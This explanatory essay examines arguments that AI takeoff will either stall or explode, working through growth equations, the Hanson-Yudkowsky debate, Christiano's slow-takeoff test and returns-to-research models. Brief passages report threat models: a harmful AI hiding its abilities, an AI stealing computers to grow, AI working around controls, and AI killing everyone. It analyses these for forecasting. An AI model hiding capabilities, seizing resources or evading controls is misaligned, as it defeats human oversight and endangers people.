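# Bimodal and knife-edge arguments in AI forecasting, and how to test them

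## What it means to say that middling outcomes are unlikely

Some arguments about artificial intelligence hold that moderate outcomes are the least likely and that the probability lies mostly at the extremes, whereas most forecasts treat the middle of the range as the safest guess. These arguments appear in debates about takeoff, timelines and races. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the argument is that AI's improvement of itself will either stall or accelerate explosively. The argument about timelines is that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability at most intellectual work, either soon or much later. The argument about races is that either one developer will win outright or nobody will get far ahead.

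Plans for middling outcomes, such as safety rules that depend on years of experience with moderately powerful systems, are wasted if those outcomes are improbable. But if the arguments against middling outcomes are wrong, people who accept them will neglect the case they are most likely to face.

### The common form of the argument

The takeoff version is the clearest, and it rests on three premises:

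1. AI progress is a feedback process. Better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI.
2. The strength of the feedback depends on a number with a threshold. Above the threshold progress accelerates, and below it progress slows down.
3. That number is unlikely to lie near the threshold.

The research group Epoch AI states the second premise plainly in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Suppose that AI has taken over AI research. If a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage improvement in what the AI researchers then produce, progress speeds up. Epoch AI calls this outcome "foom", a term borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If the resulting improvement is smaller, the outcome is "fizzle". Which outcome occurs depends on whether the returns to software research are above or below 1. A footnote sets aside the case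 where the two percentages are equal as a "knife-edged scenario".

That simplification is fair for explaining a model, but it doesn't yet support the third premise. A continuous quantity has almost no chance of taking any one exact value, but it may well land close to that value. Hardly anyone is 170 centimetres tall to the tenth decimal place, but many people are within two centimetres of that height. So the argument needs a reason to think that the returns to research are far from 1, beyond the fact that 1 is a single point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the argument, stated the premise as a claim about size in his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, where he described a gradual takeoff as a "keyhole" that a self-improving system would probably miss.

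### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

The threshold and the feedback loop entered the discussion separately. The threshold comes from Turing (1950), who was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared minds with atomic piles, as the first nuclear reactors were called. A neutron entering a pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

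Turing described these remarks as "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not think he had proved anything. He set a precise threshold of one new idea per idea received, but gave no reason to expect minds or machines to be far from it. He sorted animals, most people and a few people by which side of the threshold they fall on, without saying how far from it they are.

The loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the better-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine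 could design better machines, and Good argued that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on, with the improvement halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever as much as 22% better than the first. An explosion happens only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and Good didn't include that condition. The modern argument adds Turing's threshold to Good's loop to supply such a condition.

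### Feedback and the kinds of growth

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes its own input. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a microphone near its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound from the speaker, which plays it again, louder. Diminishing returns work against a loop. They set in when each further unit of effort or ability adds less than the one before, as with the shrinking improvements in the line of machines above.

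Models of AI progress often put both into one equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here A is the thing that improves, such as the efficiency of AI software; dA/dt is its rate of improvement; k is a constant that scales that rate; and the growth exponent p measures how strongly the rate depends on A. When p is 0, there is no feedback, and A grows linearly, by the same amount each year. When p is between 0 and 1, feedback has diminishing returns, so doubling A raises the rate of improvement but less than doubles it. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When p is above 1, that percentage keeps rising. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity.

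The table shows three quantities that start at 100 and at first grow at a rate of 10 a year. The hyperbolic column uses p = 2.

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

After two years the columns are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After nine, nobody could confuse them.

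The infinity in the last row is a property of the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality some time before that date. It may still be a good guide until then, and if the ceiling is high enough, it could describe an enormous rise in ability. Exponential models also stop matching reality at some point. Smartphone sales, an example in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, grew explosively from 2010 until the market was saturated in about 2015. Over its whole history, this kind of growth follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

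In the best-known hyperbolic forecast, made in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way, as Gibbs (2026) recounts in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The curve gave fairly accurate projections through the 1980s and began to go wrong around 1993. By the forecast date the population was a little over 8 billion, up from about 3 billion in 1960. It had kept rising at a slower pace, rather than exploding or collapsing. The outcome was middling even though the hyperbola had fitted the past well, because people chose to have fewer children, a change in behaviour that the model did not allow for.

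### A threshold, an unstable process and a forecast with two peaks

Someone who says that AI progress is "on a knife-edge" may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

A knife-edge condition is a requirement in a model that a parameter take one exact value, where any departure from that value leads to a different kind of long-run result. A familiar example is an epidemic's reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. *Modeling the impact of public response on the COVID-19 pandemic in Ontario* explains that the disease is likely to die out if R stays below 1, and that transmission grows if R is above 1. The number of new cases holds steady only if R is exactly 1.

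Instability is a property of a process in the world. The middle is unstable if anything that starts near it moves away over time. A pencil balanced on its point is unstable because the slightest lean makes it lean further.

A bimodal forecast is a probability distribution with two peaks and less probability between them. Bimodality is a property of the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a friend writes to say what day she will arrive, but her handwriting is bad and the date could be the 3rd or the 8th. A sensible forecast of her arrival has one peak on each of those dates and puts very little probability on the 5th.

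Her letter shows that a distribution can have two peaks without a threshold or an unstable process. Her journey is stable, and the peaks come from what the reader of the letter doesn't know. A phone call would remove one of them without changing her travel plans.

The upright pencil is unstable even though no parameter is near a critical value. It falls whatever its length or weight. Being upright does require an exact position, but that position is a state the pencil passes through, whereas a knife-edge condition concerns a fixed number in the law that governs the motion. The forecast need not have two peaks either. An observer who sees the pencil leaning left will expect it to fall left, and one who sees no lean will consider every direction equally likely.

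The remaining step, from a threshold to the other two claims, matters most for AI because the common form of the argument starts from a threshold. The first of those claims, instability, does not follow from a threshold. In the growth equation, p = 1 is a knife-edge, since growth falls behind every exponential if p is slightly lower and reaches a singularity if p is slightly higher. But p is a constant, so nothing in the equation pushes it away from 1.

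Something in the world may even pull a parameter towards its threshold. After the first 30 days of the COVID-19 epidemic, R "hovered around one" virtually everywhere, according to Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020), in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*. Before 2020 one could have expected either a fizzle or an explosion in each country, on the grounds that R depends on the biology of a virus, the crowding of cities and people's habits, which have no cause to combine to a number near 1. R probably stayed near 1 because people grew careful when infections rose and relaxed when they fell. Costello, Watts and Howe (2023), in *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution*, treat this response as a kind of thermostat, and their model centres R on a median of 1. Two other modelling papers reach a similar result by different routes. In *Individual risk-aversion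 responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, individual reactions to risk are enough to bring R to about 1. *Memory effects in disease modelling through kernel estimates with oscillatory time history* adds that standard epidemic models without such feedback could keep R so close to 1 only by fine-tuning.

The models are explanations after the fact, and R did move above and below 1 as waves came and went. Still, although the threshold at 1 was as sharp as any in the AI literature, the sensible forecast of R for a randomly chosen country had a single peak at that threshold.

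People can also hold a parameter near its threshold on purpose. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's equivalent of R was 1.0006. Neutron levels doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000 times before Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. A number drawn at random would hardly ever fall so close to 1, but Fermi reached it by having a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a few inches at a time. Whether a similar control, or a worried public, could hold AI research near its threshold is an empirical question. An AI, unlike uranium, might work around whatever slows it down, which Yudkowsky gives as a reason for doubt.

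Even with no thermostat and no rod, a sharp threshold can leave a forecast with a single peak, because the difference in kind appears only in the long run. Three quantities again start at 100 and initially grow by 10 a year, but now p is 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After ten years they stand at 259, 272 and 287, so a forecaster who is unsure which value of p is right has no reason to forecast two peaks at that horizon. After ninety years they stand at about 61,000, 810,000 and one trillion, and the third is ten years from its singularity.

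## The argument that self-improving AI either stalls or explodes

Yudkowsky made the keyhole argument in November and December 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later exchanges.

The argument starts from two historical periods in which the improver stayed much the same while the thing it worked on got better. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection improved animal brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, while selection itself hardly changed. Then people, whose brains hardly changed either, built up science and technology, which grew roughly exponentially or a little faster.

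An AI that rewrites its own program would end that separation. Yudkowsky compares it with reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest collects $10 a year and has had $30 after three years. Someone who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth from the same bond. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Improvers that stayed constant have produced steady or accelerating progress.
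2. A self-rewriting AI feeds its improvements back into the improver.
3. This feedback exaggerates whatever the returns were. Progress should "either peter out rapidly", because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or run away.
4. Only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a gradual takeoff, and such a law is unlikely.

Some self-improving programs had already stalled by 2008. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but it speeds itself up only once, by perhaps 50%. Eurisko, Doug Lenat's program for modifying its own rules of thumb, got a little further before it stalled. Yudkowsky expected early AIs to stall in the same way until their programmers had improved them enough that they could keep improving without help.

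But if programmers keep working on AI, a stall is temporary. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky describes civilisation as turning over AI projects like cards in a deck until a fast-improving one comes up. So a single AI may stall or explode, but his forecast for the world has one peak, at an explosion.

The evidence for the first premise also bears mainly on explosion. Yudkowsky points out that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. If better brains had become much harder to find, the later step should have taken far longer. He allows that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which would hide some diminishing returns. Other records in the 2013 report suggest diminishing returns. Computing power must grow exponentially for a chess program's rating to rise steadily, and Yudkowsky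 suspects that exponentially rising investment in science has produced roughly constant progress in many fields, which he blames on social factors. Even if the evolutionary record is a good guide, it suggests only that returns are high, while the keyhole argument requires middling returns to be improbable.

### An exact law of diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that takeoff will be gradual only if the growth exponent p is close to 1. The second is that an AI's speed is unlikely to match the timescales on which people live.

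A calculation that Yudkowsky himself calls naive illustrates the claim about the exponent. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and are then replaced by programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 because the programs now run twice as fast, and the third takes 4.5. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds 36 months.

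This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needs more than the one before, the result changes:

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | First three doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5 | 3 years | Singularity at 3 years |
| 1.8 times | 18, 16.2, 14.6 | 10 years | Singularity at 15 years |
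| 2 times | 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | Exponential growth |
| 2.2 times | 18, 19.8, 21.8 | 24 years | Ever slower growth |
| 4 times | 18, 36, 72 | About 1,500 years | Ever slower growth |

The middle row, where p is 1, is the knife-edge of the growth equation and represents the exactly right law of diminishing returns. The rows on either side are also gradual takeoffs, at least for the first thousandfold gain, which takes 10 years in one and 24 in the other. A gradual takeoff therefore only requires the law to fall within a range, and the 2008 posts don't estimate how likely that is.

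Feedback alone does not push growth towards an extreme either. In Yudkowsky's own example of a bond, reinvesting the interest turns linear growth into exponential growth, which is the middle case between stalling and exploding. He expected something wilder from AI because several layers of improvement would feed into one another, with jumps and bottlenecks. He also wrote that these complications make it impossible to predict the trajectory quantitatively with mathematics. We can know that the middle range is narrow without being able to predict the trajectory, but to call that range unlikely we need some idea of how probability is spread across the possible trajectories.

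### The human timescale

*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* reproduces a reply to a commenter in which Yudkowsky makes the claim about speed. He sums up his whole analysis as the prediction that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He argues that people think of weeks and decades as the natural pace of events because they live at that pace. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for people to survive, and he thinks an AI's speed is likewise apt to fall outside the range that people find comfortable.

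A few days later, Yudkowsky put numbers on the idea. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He thought that an AI that took off at all would probably need either fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> operations or more than 10<sup>19</sup>, because the range between them "isn't all that wide a target". He compared people who find this startling to a man who thinks he has a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or not.

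This version has no threshold, and under compound growth the rate constant can take any value. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in about 35 years, and at 2,000% a year, compounded continuously, it doubles in under two weeks. No rate between them marks a change in behavior. Yudkowsky's claim survives this objection only as a claim about how a forecaster should spread probability over speeds.

The answer then depends heavily on the range of speeds considered. Yudkowsky mentions the scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, which covers about 61 powers of ten. The stretch from a week to a century takes up 6% of that scale. No AI can run an experiment in a Planck time, which is far shorter than any event in a computer. On a scale from one second to a million years, the same stretch takes up 28%.

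There is also evidence about where on the scale an AI would start, because people design and test the first systems and build the factories that make their chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts a loop as recursive self-improvement even while people do almost all the work, and a loop like that begins at human speed. An estimate based only on the full range of possible speeds ignores this evidence. The loop may well speed up later, but then how long it spends at moderate speeds depends on the returns to research.

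Yudkowsky called the calculation "a pretty naive version", and two days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years. Two years is about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which is the exact middle of the supposedly improbable region on his scale. So his main argument in 2008 didn't depend on the claim about timescales.

Yudkowsky has made a similar point about levels of ability. Early in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, he said a close result would surprise him most, because programs pass quickly through the small range of human-level skill. AlphaGo won by four games to one. He said AI was about level with the best players for one week in late January. Chess engines, however, improved gradually, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.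 How long a machine stays near the human level seems to vary with the task, and neither game involved a program that redesigned itself.

### Three cases and a pile of uranium

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He describes the possible answers using the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. He calls this factor k, but it is different from the constant k in the growth equation.

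If k is below one, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose, for example, that an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it invests. A thousand units of work produce a gain of 3 (in base 10). Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. Even millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.

If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". AI does a small part of the world's mental work at first and a larger part as it gets cheaper, so economic growth speeds up smoothly. Yudkowsky says this is roughly Hanson's view, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

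The "explosion" needs k far above one and quick reinvestment. In this scenario, an AI makes large gains by rewriting its software or by renting or stealing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

The report thus treats the middle case as a serious position with its own argument, but Yudkowsky still expects "bottleneck or breakthrough". He grants that some AIs would make slow, steady progress at improving themselves, but says that the border region they occupy "need not be wide" and that any AI inside it would be moving towards explosion. On this view the middle is unstable, because the AI's changing ability carries it out even if the law governing its progress stays fixed. This leaves open how long the crossing would take, and the Chicago pile of 1942 is a useful comparison for that question.

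When a uranium atom splits, it releases most of its neutrons at once, and these are called prompt neutrons. In Yudkowsky's account, about 0.6% arrive later, when fragments of the atom break down. The pile's k of 1.0006 counted both kinds. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. Their delay slowed its growth, so it took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky says that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

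At that value of k, doubling takes about 1,156 generations of neutrons in either case, but one pile is 1,200 times faster because its generations are that much shorter. Knowing which side of the threshold a process is on, and how far past it, is therefore not enough to tell how fast the process runs.

Yudkowsky warns that if Fermi had kept adding uranium without understanding delayed neutrons, the slow growth would have given way to a disaster. Growth becomes fast at a k of about 1.006, where the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Between 1 and 1.006 growth is gradual. That band is narrow because so few neutrons are delayed, and a larger slow component would widen it. If half of the return on AI research had to pass through some slow step, such as building a chip factory, the fast half could not sustain itself until the total k reached 2. Yudkowsky expects AI to get most of its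 early gains from software, which would make the band narrow. That expectation is about bottlenecks in AI research, and the behavior of uranium is not evidence for it.

The pile's threshold in k also differs from the threshold in the exponent p, because it separates shrinking from growing rather than growth that slows from growth that speeds up. At any constant k above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, whether k is 1.0006 or the roughly 2.3 that Yudkowsky gives for a nuclear explosion. A pile can therefore show that a small change may start a chain reaction, but not that exponential growth is a delicate balance.

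### Hanson and the wider economy

Hanson thought the feedback argument left out too many factors. In an economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and together they usually produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two mutually reinforcing factors and ignores the rest, including diminishing returns, can show growth going to infinity. By Hanson's count, growth rates have jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. AIs' ability to redesign themselves would be one new factor among many, and most new factors don't cause such a jump.

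Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. No one had planned a tighter loop of self-improvement, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, however good the central idea is. By the same reasoning, a single AI project would depend on the rest of the economy and grow along with it.

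Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part. It improved the engineers' tools but not their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. Hanson accepted that this would be new but disputed how much it would matter. Engelbart's failure shows that a real feedback loop can be too weak to take off, but it is only weak evidence about the strength of a loop that nobody had yet built.

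Hanson estimated that the economy would have a doubling time of between a month and a year in its next era, and so would grow a thousandfold in ten months to ten years. Such a takeoff falls inside the window that Yudkowsky had called a small target. They disagreed more sharply about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%.

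### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best-known later case for a gradual takeoff is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it first. Before there is an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be a mediocre one that already speeds up research and changes the economy. He agrees that growth will eventually become explosive, but denies that it will skip the stages in between.

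Christiano proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even the "slow" outcome would be far outside modern experience. He gave the fast outcome a probability of about one third, so he did not consider a sudden takeoff absurd.

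Yudkowsky replied that the intermediate stages might not show up in economic output. Regulators could keep driverless cars off the roads until a much more powerful AI had arrived, and an AI that meant harm would have reason to hide its abilities. He also expects AI's abilities themselves to jump, as he thinks abilities did between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only humans went on to build spaceships.

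Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities may have been within easy reach for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and would adopt them as they appeared. Yudkowsky countered that brains selected for chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, so a design that generalises that widely exists. This is a reason to take the possibility of a jump seriously, but a single case with a good alternative explanation can't make a jump the default expectation.

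*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the test can class gradual AI development as a fast takeoff, because AI could have little effect on total output until late. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and the AI sector doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy doubles every 25 years. Just under three years later, total output begins its first one-year doubling. It rises by only 66% over the four years before that, so the test classes the takeoff as fast. If the AI sector doubles every nine months instead, the test classes the takeoff as slow. In both cases the AI sector grows exponentially at a constant rate, with no explosion.

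The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. At least one period comes close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the preceding 1,200. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fell, so the episode looks partly like a recovery. A recovery can therefore meet the four-to-one criterion as well as a takeoff can.

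### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They again cite nuclear piles and the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and add that feedback loops often cause threshold effects. They suggest the missing piece might be long-term memory, a model a few times larger, or a new architecture that takes another decade. They say nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close current systems are to them.

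In 2008, Yudkowsky thought the historical record came close to ruling out a gradual takeoff. He and Soares now make a much weaker claim. They call very rapid self-improvement "decently likely" and no longer argue that a gradual path would need an exact law of diminishing returns.

Their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds either. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. The thresholds support their call to act early. If ability can jump, there may be little time left to respond once AI is slightly better than people at everything. Even a modest chance of a sudden jump makes waiting dangerous, so this advice doesn't need a forecast with two peaks.

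## Returns to research and the threshold at one

The exact law of diminishing returns in Yudkowsky's keyhole argument has a precise counterpart in economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced the semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more people looking for them. The model can explain why the economy grew at a roughly constant rate through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Several recent models of self-improving AI borrow its central equation:

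dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) scales how much each of them gets done. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers often duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

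So a constant workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. But if the workforce grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, for example, a workforce that grows by 5% a year ends up improving technology by about 10% a year.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now let AI do all the research. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. If C is the stock of computing power, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

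dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens with C fixed. Then δC<sup>λ</sup> is a constant k, and the model reduces to the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup> with p = 1 + λ − β. Feedback adds λ to the exponent, because better software means more researchers, and the growing difficulty of ideas subtracts β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when r is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact relation as p − 1 = β(r − 1).

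L = CA leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It is also a strong assumption because it implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the opposite concern, that the equation may understate what could happen because it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and an AI could also work on making itself cleverer.

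The equation has an exact solution. Write A<sub>0</sub> for the starting level and g for the growth rate at the start. If p is not 1, then

A(t) = A<sub>0</sub>[1 − (p − 1)gt]<sup>−1/(p−1)</sup>

When r is below 1, p − 1 is negative, so the bracket keeps growing and A rises as a power of time. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and A eventually grows like the fourth power of time. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A never stops rising, so the name "fizzle" somewhat overstates the slowdown. When r is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and A goes to infinity at time 1/(β(r − 1)g).

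The last formula suggests that the change at the threshold is gradual. With β = 1 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, the singularity comes after one year if r is 2, ten years if r is 1.1, and a century if r is 1.01. The date moves back without limit as r falls towards 1, so the outcome does not jump from an early singularity to none.

The threshold does not depend on progress being smooth. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on how good the software already is. In their model, a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

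### What r counts

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done in the field doubles. Tadepalli shows why the cumulative total matters by integrating the equation over time, which gives A<sup>β</sup> proportional to total research, net of duplicated work. When λ is 1, doubling the total therefore multiplies A by 2<sup>1/β</sup>, so r is 1/β.

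This also explains why the threshold is at 1. If r is 1, the next doubling of software takes as much research as the field has done so far, which is twice what the last doubling took. This matches the middle row in the variations on Yudkowsky's calculation, where the workforce doubles along with the work, so every doubling takes the same 18 months.

### Two quantities called r

Anyone comparing papers on this subject has to watch the letter r. Epoch AI and Eth and Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two quantities cross 1 together and differ almost everywhere else:

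| λ | β | Ratio λ/β (r here) | Exponent 1 + λ − β (p here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

"r is above 1" means the same thing whether r is the ratio or the exponent, but "r is 2" does not. With λ = 1, a ratio of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5. An exponent of 2 would require β to be zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find, and the ratio would then be infinite. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition for an explosion as a sum rather than a fraction. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use p for λ multiplied by the share of software progress that comes from labour.

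### Ten doublings

The percentage growth rate is kA<sup>p−1</sup>, so each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2<sup>p−1</sup>, and the next doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long. In terms of r, this time factor is 2<sup>λ(1/r − 1)</sup>. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 63% as long if r is 3, as Eth and Davidson calculate.

The table adds up the time taken by ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, with λ = 1. The unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

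| r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 | 1,023 | Never |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 24.6 | Never |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 11.8 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 1.05 | 0.74 | 8.7 | 30.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

At r = 1, the last column changes from "never" to a date, but the column for ten doublings has no such jump. Raising r from 0.95 to 1.05 crosses the threshold and shortens the wait for ten doublings by just over a quarter, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 more than halves the wait and stays on the fizzle side.

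So the threshold at r = 1 applies only in the infinite limit. The time needed for any finite gain varies smoothly with r. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05. People living through either case would struggle to tell which one they were in, because each time cumulative research doubles, the growth rate falls by only 3.4% in the first and rises by only 3.5% in the second.

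The two paths separate only late. By the time the process with r = 1.05 reaches its singularity, software efficiency in the process with r = 0.95 has doubled nearly 21 times, to about two million times its starting level. Knowing only whether returns are above or below 1 is therefore of little help in predicting how the first thousandfold or millionfold gain will affect the world.

But how far r is from 1 matters a great deal. At r = 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes a hundred times as long as at r = 1, which is slow enough to count as a stall. The argument against middling outcomes therefore requires r to be something like 0.5 or 2, not 0.95 or 1.05.

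Duplicated work narrows the differences further, because a lower λ brings the path for any given r closer to the exponential one. With λ at 0.5 instead of 1, ten doublings take 75 units rather than 1,023 when r is 0.5, and 5.2 rather than 3.3 when r is 2. Even this version may overstate how much large numbers of AI researchers would speed progress. It assumes that doubling their number always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there are already, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls implausible.

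### When returns fall along the way

The table also assumes that r stays constant. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to expect this. The cost of transistors and of solar panels fell by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, for decades and across several powers of ten. But these trends describe production more directly than research, and Eth and Davidson say that a mistaken assumption in this part of their analysis could overturn the rest.

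r can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so software must eventually stop improving, and r must fall before it does. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that returns above 1 accelerate progress only while they stay above 1. They calculate that the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r kept to recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. At the central values that Li and colleagues take from that work, p is 1.39 and a tenfold rise in pace requires software to become about 370 times better, so r would have to stay near those estimates throughout that improvement.

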